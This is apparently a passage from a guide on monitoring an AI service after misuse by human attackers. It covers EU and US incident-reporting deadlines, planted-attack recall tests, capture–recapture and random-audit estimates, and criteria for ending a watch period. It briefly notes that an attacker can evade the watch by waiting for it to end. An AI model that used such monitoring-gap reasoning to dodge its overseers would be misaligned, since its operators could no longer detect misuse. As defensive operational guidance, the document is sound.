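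The EU has separate incident-reporting duties for two legal categories of AI. Foo (2025), in *AI models with systemic risks given pointers on how to comply*, reports that providers of the most powerful general-purpose models must report serious incidents to the European Commission. The Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, a voluntary code of practice, sets deadlines for these reports. Providers of high-risk AI systems report to national authorities under *Article 73* of the EU AI Act.

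| Rules | Who reports | What counts | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Frontier developers | Critical safety incident | 15 days |
| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Frontier developers | Critical safety incident | 72 hours |
| EU code of practice | Providers that have signed it | Serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| | | Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days |
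| | | Death | 10 days |
| | | Other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment | 15 days |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems | Widespread infringement of EU law, or serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| | | Death | 10 days |
| | | Other serious incidents | 15 days |

The EU code has a much lower threshold for reporting cyberattacks than the American laws. It sets no minimum number of victims or amount of damage, and a provider must report if it reasonably suspects that its model led to the breach. A repeat of the Chinese espionage campaign of 2025 might require a report in the EU within five days, but no report in California unless it did catastrophic harm. The code doesn't define a "serious" breach, so a provider has to use its judgement. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) notes that many terms in the AI Act's own definition of a serious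 incident are also vague or undefined, and that industry has criticised the resulting confusion.

It is also unclear whether Article 73 already applies in practice. Its original start date was 2 August 2026, and the European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) was meant to help providers prepare. But White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* explains that a later law delayed most Chapter III duties for stand-alone high-risk systems until 2 December 2027. Article 73 is in a different chapter, so providers need legal advice on whether they must already report.

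Article 73 also prohibits a provider from altering the system during its investigation in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the incident's causes before it has informed the authorities. Keeping an isolated copy of the old model, prompt and classifier makes it easier to comply.

Under the EU code, the provider updates its report at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, then submits a final report within 60 days. An incident is legally resolved once the provider has adopted measures to repair the harm where possible and to assess and reduce the related risks. This can happen before the attacker has gone, so the watch can continue after the incident is resolved.

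An incident that falls below all these thresholds may still create duties under privacy laws or the operator's contracts with customers. The operator should find out which duties could apply before an incident happens, since 72 hours leaves little time for legal research.

### Estimating what the monitoring misses

An absence of alerts is reassuring only if the monitoring would have caught the attacker. One way to check is to have a tester open ordinary accounts and repeat the original attack from start to finish, without telling the reviewers. This tests the logs, the detection rules and the reviewers' decisions together.

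Suppose testers plant 20 attacks and reviewers identify 10. The estimated recall is 50%, but with so few attacks the true figure could be anywhere from 27% to 73%. With 100 attacks and 50 identified, the range narrows to about 40% to 60%. The testers should vary the wording, payment methods and timing of the attacks. They also need to keep any harmful output out of circulation and record the test accounts in a separate, restricted list so that the results don't distort the service's baselines.

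Planted attacks measure recall only for methods the testers think of. Reports from outsiders may reveal other methods. Under the European Commission's code, providers should check police and media reports, social media, research papers and incident databases, and tell users and business customers how to report incidents. Anthropic also finds some cases through intelligence partners and public sources.

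Outside reports can help estimate how many of an attacker's accounts remain undetected. Suppose the invented service's monitoring has found 15 of the attacker's accounts. Banks and victims independently report phishing pages, which the operator traces to eight accounts, six of which are among the 15. The monitoring has therefore found 75% of the reported accounts. If it has found the same share of all the attacker's accounts, the total is 15 / 0.75 = 20. The reports added two accounts to the 15, so about three are still undetected.

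Biologists use the same calculation, called capture–recapture, to estimate animal populations. It assumes the two ways of finding accounts are independent, which may be wrong here. Victims and the operator are both more likely to notice an account that sends thousands of phishing emails. The monitoring then appears better than it is, and the estimated total is too low. With only eight reported accounts, the estimate is also very rough.

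The third method is a random audit of accounts that no rule has flagged. If reviewers check 3,000 and find no misuse, the 95% upper bound on the share of abusive accounts is 3 / 3,000, or 0.1%. In a service with 200,000 accounts, that could still mean 200 abusive accounts, ten times the 20 the operator is looking for. If 20 are there, a random sample of 3,000 has a 74% chance of containing none. The audit would also take all four reviewers 30 working days.

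The sample would need almost 28,000 accounts, or 280 days of work, to have a 95% chance of including at least one of the attacker's 20 accounts. If reviewers recognised only 83% of the attacker's accounts, as in the small study of security analysts, the sample would need nearly 34,000.

The audit becomes practical if the operator can narrow the search. Suppose 6,000 of the active accounts opened after the first ban, and all 20 of the attacker's accounts are among them. A random sample of about 830 then has a 95% chance of including at least one of the 20, and the reviewers can finish it in just over eight days. But this assumes that the attacker has no older accounts in reserve and no stolen keys. Checking a few older accounts each day gives a little protection if that assumption is wrong.

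Anthropic searched more selectively when it examined 30 days of activity associated with what it calls adversarial state institutions. It found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science and some with notable potential for misuse. A targeted search like this finds more per hour than a random audit, but it can't estimate how common misuse is across the service.

### How many quiet days are enough

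Microsoft leaves the criteria for ending a watch period to the operator. The length of the quiet period should depend on how active a returning group would be and how much of its activity the operator would detect.

If all 20 of the attacker's accounts were busy, the operator would probably notice within days. A small, careful group is harder to rule out. Suppose it would cause one detectable event every ten days on average, such as generating a complete phishing page. If the events are independent and the group's activity is steady, the chance that an active group goes unnoticed is:

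chance of no alarm = e^(−days watched × share of events caught / average days between events)

If misuse continues at an average of one event every 10 days and the monitoring catches every event, the chance of seeing none in 30 days is e^(−3), or about 5%. If the monitoring catches only half of the events, the operator sees one every 20 days and needs 60 quiet days for the same assurance. The next table gives the quiet days needed in other cases.

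| Average time between events | All events caught | Half caught | A quarter caught |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 2 days | 6 | 12 | 24 |
| 10 days | 30 | 60 | 120 |
| 30 days | 90 | 180 | 360 |

The operator estimates the share of events caught by running tests with planted attacks. If the monitoring catches 10 of 20 planted attacks, the true share could be as low as 27%, which would require 111 quiet days before ending the watch. If it catches 50 of 100, the lower end of the range is about 40%, and 75 quiet days are enough. The extra 80 tests may therefore allow the operator to end the watch 36 days earlier.

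The 5% is the chance of silence if the group is active, not the chance that the group is active after a silence. The second chance also depends on how likely a return was in the first place. Thirty quiet days with perfect detection would lower the operator's estimate of the chance that the group is active from 80% to about 17%, or from 20% to about 1%.

The formula also fails if the attacker waits for the watch to end. The operator shouldn't announce the end date, but secrecy doesn't help much against someone willing to wait six months. The known cases suggest that attackers with unfinished work come back quickly, as the virology platform's operator did. But slow returns are harder to connect with the original incident, so they may be missing from the published cases.

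For these reasons, the operator should not end the watch only because it has seen no further misuse. The invented service could end its watch when it meets all of these conditions.

| What to check | Condition for ending the watch |
|---|---|
| Quiet period | 75 days since the last confirmed renewed attack |
| Planted attacks | Reviewers identify at least 50 of 100 |
| Fix | 6,000 clean runs of the original attack since the service last changed |
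| New accounts | No sign of the attacker in a random sample of 830 |
| Leftover access | Every key and document from the time of the intrusion is accounted for |
| Review queue | No unreviewed alarms related to the incident |

Days when the logs or detection rules weren't working don't count towards the 75-day quiet period. If reviewers confirm another attack, the period starts again. A change to the model or a safeguard restarts the count of clean runs, and a major change to the detection rules calls for new planted attacks. Someone who did not build the fix should decide whether the service has met the conditions.

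An operator with a small team may never meet all the conditions for ending the watch. In that case, it can set a date, perhaps after six months, when managers must choose between paying for more reviewers and accepting a stated risk. Without such a date, a watch can continue long after reviewers have stopped looking carefully.

### Permanent checks and retired rules

Ending the watch means stopping the checks that take a lot of staff time. The rule that follows the attacker's sequence of steps flagged 35 accounts in the trial, more than a third of what the reviewers can check in a day. The operator can keep logging the rule's matches and run a CUSUM on the daily count, so that reviewers are alerted only when the count shows a lasting rise.

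The rule that blocks the original phishing template was due to expire with the watch, but it flagged only one account in the trial, so keeping it would add almost no work. The rule for internet addresses will already have expired after 14 days, and the one for cards and devices can run for its full 90 days. The operator can delete the rule that logs every imitation login page if the new classifier finds the same conversations with fewer false alarms.

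Other checks should become permanent because they also protect against future incidents. The operator keeps the incident's test set and runs it after every change to the service. File hashes and the hourly tests for unannounced changes need little attention once they are running. Two planted attacks and 100 random audits would take the reviewers only about one day a month. A hundred audits are too few to find a small group reliably, but the planted attacks might reveal that an update has broken the logging.

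The operator planned to delete the restricted archive of incident texts at the end of the watch. Providers that have signed the EU code must keep their documentation of a serious incident for at least five years, subject to other EU laws such as those on privacy. They may therefore need to keep part of the archive even after deleting unrelated customer conversations.

Before closing the watch, the operator should write down what would reopen it. A confirmed link to one of the banned accounts is an obvious reason. If an honest user sends the old template about once every 50 days, a single copy isn't enough reason to reopen the watch. Two copies in the same week would be a better trigger, since that would happen by chance in fewer than 1% of weeks.
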